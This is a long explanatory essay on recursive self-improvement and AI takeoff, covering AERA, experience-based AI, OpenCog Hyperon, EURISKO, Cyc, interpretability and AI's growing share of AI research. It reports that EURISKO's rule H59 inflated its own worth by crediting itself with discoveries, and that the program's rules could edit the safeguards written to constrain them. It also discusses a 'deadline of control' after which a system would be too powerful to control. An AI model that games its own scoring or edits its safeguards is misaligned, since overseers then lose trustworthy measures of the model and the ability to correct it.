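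The people in the first experiment were two of the system's developers, and in the second, S1 talked to one of the people it had watched. Nivel and colleagues had good reason to think S1 would cope with strangers, because nobody was following a script, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

The difference in observation time matters more for takeoff. The second task took about 480 times as long to learn as the first, even though it covered only one topic and 100 words. Nivel and colleagues attributed the increase to the far greater number of ways to combine words into sentences. Two experiments aren't enough to establish how learning time grows with difficulty, and a system with more knowledge might learn its next task faster. Neither experiment measured that speedup, which would be the real test of recursive improvement. Nivel and colleagues wrote that it was too early to say whether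 AERA would scale.

They also pointed out that S1 could learn only from surprise, so once it could predict everything in the interviews, it could learn nothing more from them. It had no curiosity, so it couldn't design an experiment to fill a gap in its knowledge. It also had difficulty with causes it couldn't observe directly.

### Teaching instead of proof

Three years later, Thórisson and Schmidhuber joined Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, to turn AERA's approach into a general recipe, which they called experience-based AI. Although Schmidhuber had invented the Gödel machine, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) argues against relying on proof, because a proof's assumptions will always be incomplete in a world as complicated as ours, and a change worth proving may take far too long to find.

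Their alternative is to make many tiny changes and judge each by its results, rather than by a proof of what it will do. In a later talk at a conference on beneficial AI, Steunebrink (2017) said that each change should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system starts with very low confidence in a new piece of knowledge and at first uses it only to make predictions. The knowledge gains influence over the system's actions only as those predictions come true.

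Steunebrink and colleagues also argue that such a system must be capable of recursive self-improvement. They assume that the world has regularities the system can exploit and isn't too deceptive, especially while the system is young and has a teacher. The system's behavior depends entirely on its small pieces of knowledge, so it modifies itself whenever it adds, deletes or compresses them. Curiosity, which S1 lacked, leads it to seek useful experience. It uses its best current knowledge to gather more experience, which in turn improves that knowledge.

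The argument makes it plausible that the loop exists, but doesn't show how much each round adds. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, it doesn't show that *k* is above 1. A student who uses good study habits to find better ones also has a loop of this kind, but for most students it doesn't lead to runaway improvement.

They are more interested in how to teach the system safely, and propose something like a school, in which people alternate lessons with tests and decide after each test what to do with the system next. The tests should measure understanding as well as correct answers. For example, a system with little understanding can only say whether a picture of an upside-down table shows a table. A better one might explain that it would be useful as a table if someone turned it over, and an even better one might climb on a table to reach something high up.

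*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* calls for all this testing partly because people who write down a system's goals in advance may get them wrong. Testing lets them notice and correct their mistakes, but it also ties the system's growth to the pace of its human teachers. Steunebrink evidently didn't expect this to last. In his talk, he said that the teaching must be complete before a "deadline of control", after which the system would be too powerful for people to control directly. So he was counting on growth being slow at first, but not throughout the takeoff.

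### Goertzel's shared memory

Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source project OpenCog, favors a more varied design than AERA's. He thinks general intelligence needs several quite different methods of learning and reasoning, and he wants them to share one memory so that they can help each other.

The memory, called the Atomspace, is a network of nodes and links in which a link can connect several things at once, including other links. It could store "cats chase mice" and attach to that statement both the fact that Alice believes it and a weight for how likely it is to be true. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes several methods reading from and writing to this network at the same time, each helping the others as needed.

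Suppose a household robot has to work out why its battery keeps running down. A logical reasoner could search for an explanation, but there are so many facts to combine that it might never finish. A pattern-finding method finds that the battery runs down fastest on days when the robot uses the stairs, and records this in the Atomspace. The reasoner can then start its search with the stairs. Goertzel and colleagues presented a related idea at the 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence, where they used the system's attention mechanism to keep the search in logical reasoning from becoming unmanageably large.

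If methods help each other in this way, adding one could improve all the rest, and integration would speed up progress rather than slow it down as Hanson expects. But a shared memory only lets each method read what the others write, and doesn't guarantee that the information will be useful. A bad pattern could also mislead the reasoner. People still have to tune the methods to each other, which is the kind of work Thórisson wanted to get rid of.

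Goertzel's newer design, Hyperon, is meant to let the system take over some of this work. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) presents it as a much-improved successor to OpenCog. Hyperon's main novelty is MeTTa, a programming language whose programs are stored in the Atomspace as nodes and links, just as facts are. A program can therefore find, read and change another program the same way it would a fact.

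This applies to the learning methods too. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), Goertzel describes MeTTa as a language for writing both learning algorithms and the knowledge they produce. If a Hyperon system had a slow method for finding patterns, another program could in principle replace part of it with something faster, speeding up every later search. Hyperon could then rewrite the part of itself that makes improvements, which AERA can't do because its executive is fixed.

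Editing a learning method is much easier than knowing which edit would help, though. So far, people have made the large changes to this family of systems. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) traces the Atomspace back through OpenCog to the earlier Novamente Cognition Engine, so developers had carried the same central idea through three generations of software. They considered using existing databases for Hyperon but decided to build their own because their requirements were unusual.

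Hyperon hasn't produced a general AI, but its design lets it connect to outside neural networks, including language models, and search them much as it searches its own memory. *Generative AI vs. AGI* also suggests using Hyperon's logical reasoning to guide the retraining of a language model. A combined system could draw on a trained network's knowledge while keeping some of its reasoning in code that it can read and rewrite.

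### A slow childhood and a fast adulthood

Goertzel expects an intelligence explosion, but not from a newly built system. In 2009, he and Stephan Bugaj proposed a preschool for AI, where young systems would learn by playing, experimenting and talking with teachers. In a 2011 essay, he and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that an explosion would probably follow once a system reached the level of a human expert and understood its own design. They did not count the years of building and teaching before that point as part of the explosion.

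One reason to expect the pace to change at that point is that an AI has to be trained only once. Training a human scientist takes over twenty years, and each new one has to be trained from the start. If teachers spent ten years bringing an AI to the same level, they could then copy it in an afternoon. The copies could run on faster hardware as it became available, and all of them could work on improving their own design.

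Goertzel and Loosemore considered the objection that experiments take time, however clever the experimenter is, and replied that a more intelligent researcher would need fewer experiments and could run many at once. This is true of much research. If a thousand copies of S1 each watched different interviews for 20 hours, they would gather 20,000 hours of experience in less than a day. To benefit fully, they would have to merge what they had learned, which might be fairly easy in AERA because all its models have the same format.

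But some experience comes in a fixed order. A child has to learn arithmetic before algebra, and teaching a thousand children at once doesn't change that. Other lessons depend on events that nobody can hurry. Testing whether a new version of an AI manages a farm better over a whole year takes a year, unless there is a simulation accurate enough to trust. If an AI needs ten years of experience to grow up and copies can share out nine of them, the remaining year still has to pass, even with a million copies.

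Growing through experience seems to remove much of the work that slowed Thórisson's teams. Nobody had to specify how S1's models for pointing should fit with its models for speech, because the system learned this from what it saw. But it needed 20 hours to see enough for a conversation about recycling. This trade is worthwhile if systems can gain experience quickly, and language models suggest that they can. People had already written down a vast amount of their experience, so a network could absorb in months of training more than any system could have lived through. A system that learns mainly from such records could have a much shorter learning period than Goertzel or Thórisson planned for.

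Records run out, however, and a system also stops learning when its surroundings no longer give it feedback it can use to improve. S1 reached that point when the interviews stopped surprising it. Today's coding agents have a similar problem when they rewrite themselves and keep the versions that do best on a test. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tend to improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends partly on how well their makers measure improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, its progress slows or stalls. More copies or faster chips would only bring it to that point sooner. To go further, it needs harder problems, supplied by people or by the agent itself.

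## Is the limit architecture or knowledge? EURISKO and Cyc

Decades before today's coding agents, Douglas Lenat built two programs that each made a burst of discoveries and then stopped finding new ones. The second, EURISKO, could change the rules it used to make discoveries, and it is still the best-known hand-built program that did so. If a good design were enough for a program to keep improving itself, EURISKO should have continued to improve. Lenat blamed its lack of knowledge and turned to Cyc, while Yudkowsky thought the design deserved more work.

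### How AM looked for mathematics

EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctorate at Stanford. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. AM made up definitions, searched for examples of them and found patterns, but it didn't prove theorems.

Each concept in AM was a record with labeled slots for its definition, examples, worth and so on. AM also kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a particular concept, and ranked them by the strength of the reasons for doing them. It took the top task and ran the heuristics that applied to it. The heuristics could fill in a slot, create a new concept or add more tasks to the list.

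*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, a 1982 article by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, gives as an example one of these heuristics, which recommended studying what happens when both inputs to an operation are the same. Addition then becomes doubling, and multiplication becomes squaring. Another heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting operation, which took AM from multiplication to divisors. A third recommended extreme cases, so AM looked at numbers with very few divisors and arrived at the primes. AM then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

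In one hour-long run, AM defined about 200 new concepts, roughly half of them reasonable mathematics. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that its share of good concepts then fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. It started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought AM struggled because its heuristics dealt with sets, while its discoveries had moved on to arithmetic. He added some heuristics for arithmetic, but they raised the success rate only slightly.

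### Rules that could change rules

Lenat tried to fix this by having the program discover heuristics too. EURISKO, which he began in 1976, stored each heuristic as a record with slots, the same format it used for mathematical operations such as multiplication. A rule that could generalize an operation could therefore generalize another rule. Every record had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell depending on its results.

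*EURISKO* (1983), Lenat's main paper on the program, describes such a change to a rule called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic called for generalizing anything with such a record. One of H12's slots held a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant to the current task. The test joined its conditions with AND, so all of them had to hold. EURISKO made a copy of H12 that used OR instead, so any one was enough.

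Suppose the original test passed only when a task concerned a function with few known examples. The new version would pass for every function, and for anything else with few known examples. In the actual run, the new rule passed its quick test much more often, but a fuller check showed that it was irrelevant in all the extra cases.

EURISKO deleted the new rule and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalizing the slot for the quick test. EURISKO treated such rules as probably too sweeping, so it applied each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

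A heuristic could even work on itself. One heuristic was to look for more specialized versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time. The heuristic itself fit this description, so EURISKO looked for more specialized versions of it. One of the useful results was a heuristic for finding extremely specialized versions of things that usually waste time.

These are real cases of a program improving the way it makes improvements, but the improvements were small. After the failure of H12's copy, EURISKO could avoid one kind of bad edit, but it was still far from being able to identify good ones.

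### Winning at Traveller

EURISKO became famous through Traveller, a science-fiction war game with a national tournament for fleet designers. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships, with about 50 design choices for each ship. The battles needed little skill, so the better design usually won.

Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, for things like weapons, armor and damage, and started EURISKO with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into design rules, which guided the next round of changes. According to Johnson, it ran some 10,000 simulated battles before the first tournament.

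One of EURISKO's rules was that the best value for almost any design choice is nearly the most extreme one allowed. The fleet it entered in a 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of the opponent's 20, and then destroyed the last one. EURISKO won the tournament, although Lenat had never played the game before.

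Many of its discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit made no difference. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to a real navy.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armor. Its rule about nearly extreme values still worked, which helped it find a new design quickly. So what it had learned in one year sped up its work in the next, at least within the same game. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he withdrew.

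Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40 percent. The program usually ran overnight, and in the morning he deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs, but that neither of them could have won alone.

In a simulated battle, a lifeboat was the only survivor of its fleet because the enemy's weapons couldn't hit it. Lenat and colleagues explain that EURISKO didn't fully recognize the value of this, so they made sure the tournament fleet included such a ship. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out that it could hold off the enemy while the other ships withdrew for repairs, as often as necessary, and his opponent surrendered. So people did part of the job of judging improvements, which a seed AI would have to do for itself.

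### Designing chips

EURISKO's other main success was designing three-dimensional microchips, which have stacked layers of circuits. Lenat worked on this with the engineers William Sutherland and James Gibbons. The field was so new that it had no experts who could supply heuristics.

At first, the program combined regions of semiconductor and worked out how electric charge would move through them. It soon reinvented several standard devices, including the most common type of transistor. The team wasn't surprised, because these devices had very short descriptions in the language they had given the program. They then switched to a coarser description, in which a device was an arrangement of equal-sized tiles. An exhaustive search at this level produced few useful designs.

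Once EURISKO had heuristics to guide its search, one that favored symmetry led almost immediately to a new device, which had just seven regions and computed two logical functions at once. Gibbons built working examples in April 1982. The device was a real invention, and the heuristics clearly helped. But people had chosen the level of description, and Lenat thought such choices could decide whether a program discovered anything.

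### What went wrong

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. After about 500 hours, it had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. One was that if you need the inverse of an operation even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. But Lenat reported that it had found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

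Some rules also gained credit without doing anything useful. A rule called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, which excited Lenat until he saw that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The rules could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually moved a small part of the program out of their reach. Another rule called for deleting all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, but fortunately it was one of the first to be deleted.

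The failure that matters most for seed AI involved EURISKO's control code, which chose tasks and decided which rules to run. Lenat had stored this code as concepts so that EURISKO could rewrite it. When it did, he reported, "this has always resulted in bugs", which he partly blamed on the program's poor grasp of programming. EURISKO also searched its own code for places to swap two similar Lisp functions, one faster but stricter than the other. A few swaps helped, but most did nothing or broke something.

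EURISKO could improve many of the rules it followed, but not the procedure that ran them. It succeeded at programming only when it changed functions that Lenat had already divided into small, labeled pieces.

### Three explanations and no test

By the early 1980s, Lenat had a new explanation for why AM had worked. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) argued that much depended on how a program represents its ideas. AM stored each mathematical definition as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Small changes to this code often produced another meaningful definition.

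For example, AM's definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was too. If AM changed "set" to "list" in both places, it had the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. A similar change would break most other programs.

Short definitions are also easier to find. A computer can try all 8,000 three-word expressions in a language with 20 words, but no computer could ever try all of the roughly 10³⁹ thirty-word expressions. As AM built new concepts from old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them stopped producing much of value.

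Heuristics were harder still, because each consisted of two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions. Lenat spent years dividing these into dozens of small slots. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, EURISKO began to produce good heuristics. But it then needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. If this is right, a program that improves itself through small edits has to keep finding better ways to represent itself as it grows, or its edits will stop working.

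Critics doubted that anyone knew enough about AM to explain it. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of AI research based on impressive programs whose theory is unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat had described the heuristics mostly in English, and a short phrase such as "not very often" could hide code responsible for much of what AM did. He accepted many of their points but maintained that the control structure was as simple as he had said and that the complexity was in the rules.

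In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that Lenat had offered three explanations in turn (heuristics, representation and knowledge) without rigorously testing any of them. Dietterich suspected that AM hardly needed guidance because its ways of combining concepts led to so much interesting mathematics. A Carnegie Mellon student had already written a program that applied similar operations by brute force. It rediscovered many of AM's concepts, from addition to logarithms, without changing the code inside any definition.

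This is a good reason not to give AM's heuristics too much credit for its mathematics, but EURISKO's heuristics do seem to have mattered outside mathematics. Exhaustive search had done poorly at designing chips. Lenat also used EURISKO to simulate evolving animals, which barely improved when their mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided them.

### The code turns up

For decades, outsiders couldn't check any of this on EURISKO itself, because Lenat never released its code and later said he hadn't kept a copy. In November 2023, three months after his death, someone searched for filenames mentioned in his thesis. As White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, the code for both AM and EURISKO was in an online archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The files had been password-protected while Lenat was alive.

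Another programmer, known as seveno4, got EURISKO running with almost no changes on a revived version of its original Lisp system. The *EURISKO* repository includes instructions for doing the same, but reports no new discoveries. A substantial program therefore survives and still runs, but we don't know which explanation of its successes and failures is right. To find out, someone could remove some of its heuristics or change how it stores them, then compare the results. They would have to do this without Lenat, who reviewed the program's work every morning.

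### Lenat's bet on knowledge

Lenat's third explanation changed the direction of his career. Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that AM and EURISKO had enough methods but started with too little knowledge. They compared the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a forest fire. People learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so a program that knows very little will learn slowly.

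They illustrated how much knowledge people take for granted with the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York." To understand that the speaker was flying, you have to know something about statues and air travel. Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 to write down this kind of knowledge. Once it knew enough, Cyc was meant to learn more by reading, and eventually by doing its own research.

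In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) predicted that by about the end of 1994 it would make sense to let Cyc learn mostly on its own. He joked that the answer to the title's question might be September 1, 1994.

Hanson sided with Lenat, but Yudkowsky was more impressed by EURISKO's design. He wrote that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and thought the field had abandoned a promising approach. He thought that EURISKO stalled because its particular kind of self-improvement wasn't powerful enough, and that a better design might have gone further.

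LessWrong calls EURISKO one of the first recursively self-improving systems. That is fair if any feedback from one improvement to the next counts as recursive self-improvement. But Lenat had to supply new concepts for each subject and often removed the program's mistakes, so its record doesn't show how far it would have got alone.

### What became of Cyc

Cyc took far more work than Lenat had expected. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* gives figures for the project's first forty years.

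| | Forecast in 1987 | After about 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 years | About 40 years |
| Work | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Size | Under a million concepts | 30 million rules |
| Result | Fast learning from texts | No evidence of general intelligence |

The two sizes are in different units, but Cyc clearly didn't fail because people stopped adding to it. By the time *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) was published, people had written about a million of Cyc's rules by hand, and the forecast date for it to take over from them had passed. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described its commercial uses. Cyc had flagged a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other because they had once sat next to each other. But for each new job, its developers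 still interviewed experts and entered what they said.

This is strong evidence against Lenat's plan. He had predicted that learning would speed up once a program had enough hand-written knowledge, but it didn't, even after ten times the expected work. Cyc may have needed still more knowledge, or a different kind, as Hanson suggested in 2011. But that explanation can't be tested unless someone can say how much knowledge would be enough.

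Cyc's failure doesn't mean that knowledge is unimportant. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Gary Marcus argued that AI researchers still had to achieve what Lenat had attempted, which was to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. Language models have since come much closer to this than Cyc did, by learning from enormous amounts of text. They easily understand sentences like the one about the Statue of Liberty.

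The success of large neural networks supports Lenat's belief that broad ability requires a vast amount of knowledge, but it also shows that he was wrong about how a machine could get it. He and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of researchers who wanted intelligence to be simple. Large networks with a good training method acquired far more useful knowledge than Cyc's staff could write down. The learning method mattered as well as the knowledge, since Cyc had millions of facts but never became good at learning from them.

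Yudkowsky can therefore say that a better design for learning made an enormous difference. But the design that succeeded was nothing like EURISKO's, and it didn't need to rewrite its own rules to become capable. It is still unclear whether EURISKO deserved more work, because Lenat kept the code private and hardly anyone could build on it.

Learned systems have also removed one of the obstacles EURISKO faced. EURISKO had too little knowledge of programming to rewrite its control code. Today's self-editing agents rely on a base model that learned to program from huge amounts of code written by other people.

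## Is designed code easier to improve than a brain or a trained network?

Yudkowsky's argument applies more strongly to a designed mind only if such a mind is easier to improve than a brain or a trained network. To improve itself, a mind has to find the part responsible for an ability, predict what changing it will do, test the change without using many resources, and undo it if it fails.

### Reading, predicting, trying and undoing

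A living brain is hard to inspect, and changes to it are hard to predict, reverse or make precisely. Scanners show which regions are active, but not the strengths of the hundred trillion or so connections that hold a person's memories and skills. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures became much rarer, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. The surgeon hadn't foreseen this, and nobody could reverse it. Drugs wear off and doctors can switch off an implanted stimulator, but these reversible changes are crude.

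A brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Even a complete wiring diagram leaves out much of how each neuron behaves.

A brain emulation would inherit the brain's tangled design. A scientist could look up the state of any simulated neuron and still not know what that neuron was for. But the scientist could try a change on a copy of the emulation and delete the copy if it got worse. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of emulations whose owners can copy them and speed them up but understand them too poorly to make more than small tweaks. He still expects that economy to grow far faster than ours, mainly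 because workers would be easy to copy.

A trained network poses a similar problem, because its makers can read every weight but know the function of only some. A modular program is the easiest to understand, because its programmers gave the parts names and purposes.

| | Read its parts? | Predict a change? | Try it cheaply? | Undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Barely | Very roughly | No, because each trial puts a person at risk | Rarely |
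| Brain emulation | Every value, but not its meaning | Little better than for a living brain | Yes, on a copy, if there is enough computing power | Yes, from a backup |
| Trained network | Every weight, and the meaning of some patterns | Sometimes, for small changes | Yes for small changes, but not for a new training run | Yes, from saved weights |
| Modular program | Yes, if the code is well organized | Often for an isolated module, less often for a coupled one | Usually | Yes, from an earlier version |

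Any mind that runs on a computer can be backed up, copied, and run on faster chips. These are reasons to expect software to improve faster than brains, but they apply equally to trained and designed software. A designed mind's advantage over a trained one has to come from how well it can read itself and predict the effects of changes, and how little work it needs to make large ones.

### Minutes or a training run

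The case for designed code starts from Good's observation that people can change a program in minutes. Suppose a designed mind keeps missing appointments because its memory routine ranks older items too low. A programmer can change the ranking, run some tests and install the new version in a morning.

An end-to-end network, which learns every step from input to output together, has no line of code for this ranking. Its developers can train it a little further on examples of remembered appointments, which may take only hours. But to change the network's basic structure, they usually have to discard the old weights and repeat a training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

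This expense also affects research on self-improvement. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* says it would be "prohibitively expensive" to test AI agents by having them build a next-generation model, so the experimenters instead asked three models to speed up the training of a small image classifier on a single chip.

Installing improvements immediately, instead of waiting for a new training run, adds little when progress is slow but could make already very fast progress much faster, just as the interval between interest payments matters more when the interest rate is high. Suppose an AI finds improvements at a rate that adds 10 percent of its current research speed each quarter. After a year, it will be 1.49 times as fast if it installs each one immediately and 1.46 times as fast if it installs them in a new training run every quarter. If the rate is 200 percent a quarter,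 it will be about 3,000 times as fast with immediate changes and 81 times as fast with quarterly ones.

The intervals between models are also getting short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. The runs may have overlapped, so each could have taken longer than the gap between finish dates. Developers also test many ideas on small models, then combine the successful ones in the next large run, although an idea that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one.

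A designed mind would save less time than the appointment example suggests. A programmer can quickly test whether the mind recalls the right appointments with the new ranking, but testing whether the whole mind has become better at science could take as long as it would for a trained network.

### Readable code that people don't understand

People who work on a large program can read its code but may still not know what it will do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's AI model, with little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

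The jobs ran on ordinary software that people had designed, yet the quickest way to explain the fault was to experiment. A mind made of many interdependent modules would presumably have similar faults in its code. Reading its parts separately may not help much either. Anyone can understand one of Cyc's 30 million rules and still know very little about what it implies in combination with the others.

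The same story could also support Yudkowsky, because the AI solved the problem much faster than people would have. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic explains that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in their heads. An AI might not, so it could understand its own code even if its programmers don't.

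But an AI that good at reading code would also be good at improving trained networks, because their training programs are ordinary code. To show that the designed mind has an advantage, Yudkowsky's defenders would need to find an improvement that is easier to make by understanding a mind's inner workings than by changing how it learns.

### Reading and editing trained networks

Researchers can now interpret more of a trained network than Yudkowsky's early papers suggest. A network typically represents many concepts as overlapping patterns in the same neurons. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They then check which inputs activate each feature.

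Zhang and colleagues review this work in their paper on introspection. In one example, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found features that distinguish people and places a model knows about from those it doesn't. As they expected, changing the strength of these features altered how often the model made things up. This is much like a programmer changing a variable whose purpose they know.

Most of a trained network is harder to read than designed code. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps a model took to answer particular prompts. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

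Editing trained networks has had mixed success too. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed weights in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts. For example, an edited model might put the tower in Rome but still recommend visiting the Louvre the same afternoon. In a well-designed database, a programmer could change the tower's location once, and every routine that looked it up would use the new location.

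These edits also correct or redirect what a model already does. Large gains in general ability still come from training, and training doesn't require anyone to know which weights to change.

### What models know about themselves

A model that could accurately describe its own workings might suggest changes that outside researchers would miss. Zhang and colleagues find that the evidence is mixed. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behavior and found that they did this better than other models trained on the same information, which suggests that a model has some access to itself that an outsider lacks. But Song and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models' statements about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences and found no sign of such access, because a model predicted its own judgments no better than those of a similar model.

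Song and colleagues also proposed a test for real introspection. A system has to learn about its internal states more reliably, or with less computation, than an outside observer could. Most of what models report about themselves fails this test. For example, a model that says it is unsure may only be repeating how people talk when they are unsure.

The addition example shows how wrong a model's description of itself can be. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying. It had learned to explain addition from people's writing, separately from learning to do it.

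Models do better at describing their habits. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices without mentioning risk in the training, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Other work finds that models can monitor some of their internal activity, but Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that this is a small fraction of the total. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identified an internal space that models use to reason and to monitor themselves before they answer.

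Even accurate information of this kind may not be enough for a model to modify itself. A model that correctly reports that it takes too many risks still can't identify which weights to change, though it could suggest training data that rewards caution.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system needs much more complete self-knowledge to keep improving without human help. They start from von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines. His self-reproducing machine avoids this because it carries a description of itself, which it uses to build a copy and then passes on to that copy. They propose that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation well enough to choose useful changes.

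Their formal version is a program that does three things to its own code, in order:

f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T

First, *f_T* simulates the code for at most *T* steps, since the simulation might otherwise run forever. Then *V* evaluates what happened, and *M* uses the evaluation to write a modified version, which becomes the next program. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the 1930s, guarantees that some program can apply this procedure to itself.

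The program can even replace the code that does the replacing, in at most three steps. It stores the new code as unused data, redirects control to it, and then overwrites the old code, which is no longer running.

A completeness theorem shows that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program. A partial converse shows that if a finite, self-contained program can deliberately change every part of itself, it must contain a description of its whole working code and something that can read that description.

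The theorems are about which programs are reachable, and most reachable programs are no better than the starting program. One lemma uses a program that accepts every change and works through the possibilities in order. That program would pass through some excellent designs, but it would have no mechanism for stopping at them.

The claim that matters for takeoff is that only a system with this architecture can keep modifying itself recursively. That claim is a conjecture, and the converse theorem supports it only for systems that can change every part of themselves. A system might improve greatly while leaving some of its parts fixed, as when an agent rewrites its scaffold but not its base model. Zhang and colleagues also say that meeting the condition wouldn't guarantee better performance, which depends on how good *V* and *M* are.

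They conclude that today's language models haven't been shown to cross the threshold. A model can't normally read its own weights while it runs, and it has far too many to fit in its context window (the text it can consider at once). They describe this as an assessment of current architectures, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

The answer depends largely on what counts as the system. A laboratory's training code, its data and the network's random starting values together specify the finished network without listing its weights, because running the code again should produce almost the same network. If the system is the whole laboratory pipeline rather than the network, it already has a description of itself that a model can edit. A model could then design its successor without understanding a single weight, but it would have to wait for a training run to see the result.

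### AI's share of AI research

Models already help train other models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague instruction.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which reported the coding and research results below in mid-2026. The last row comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the company's research is done by AI.

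| Work | What Claude did | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Wrote over 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025 | People directed and reviewed the work |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | Went from a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | People set the goal and the tests in advance |
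| An open problem in AI safety | Closed 97 percent of the gap between a floor and a ceiling, while two researchers closed 23 percent in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Beat the researcher's choice in 64 percent of 129 cases | The cases were ones in which the researcher had taken a detour |
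| Leading research and development | Led 26 percent of the work in August 2026 | People supervised all of it |

The 52-fold speedup is the clearest case of a learned system improving the code that trains learned systems. It required a program that Claude could read and a quick way to time each version, but no understanding of Claude's weights.

The 26 percent figure uses a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. Claude "leads" at level 4, which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* The share had been below 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and no area of the work had reached level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company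 acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that they can involve AI judging the work of AI.

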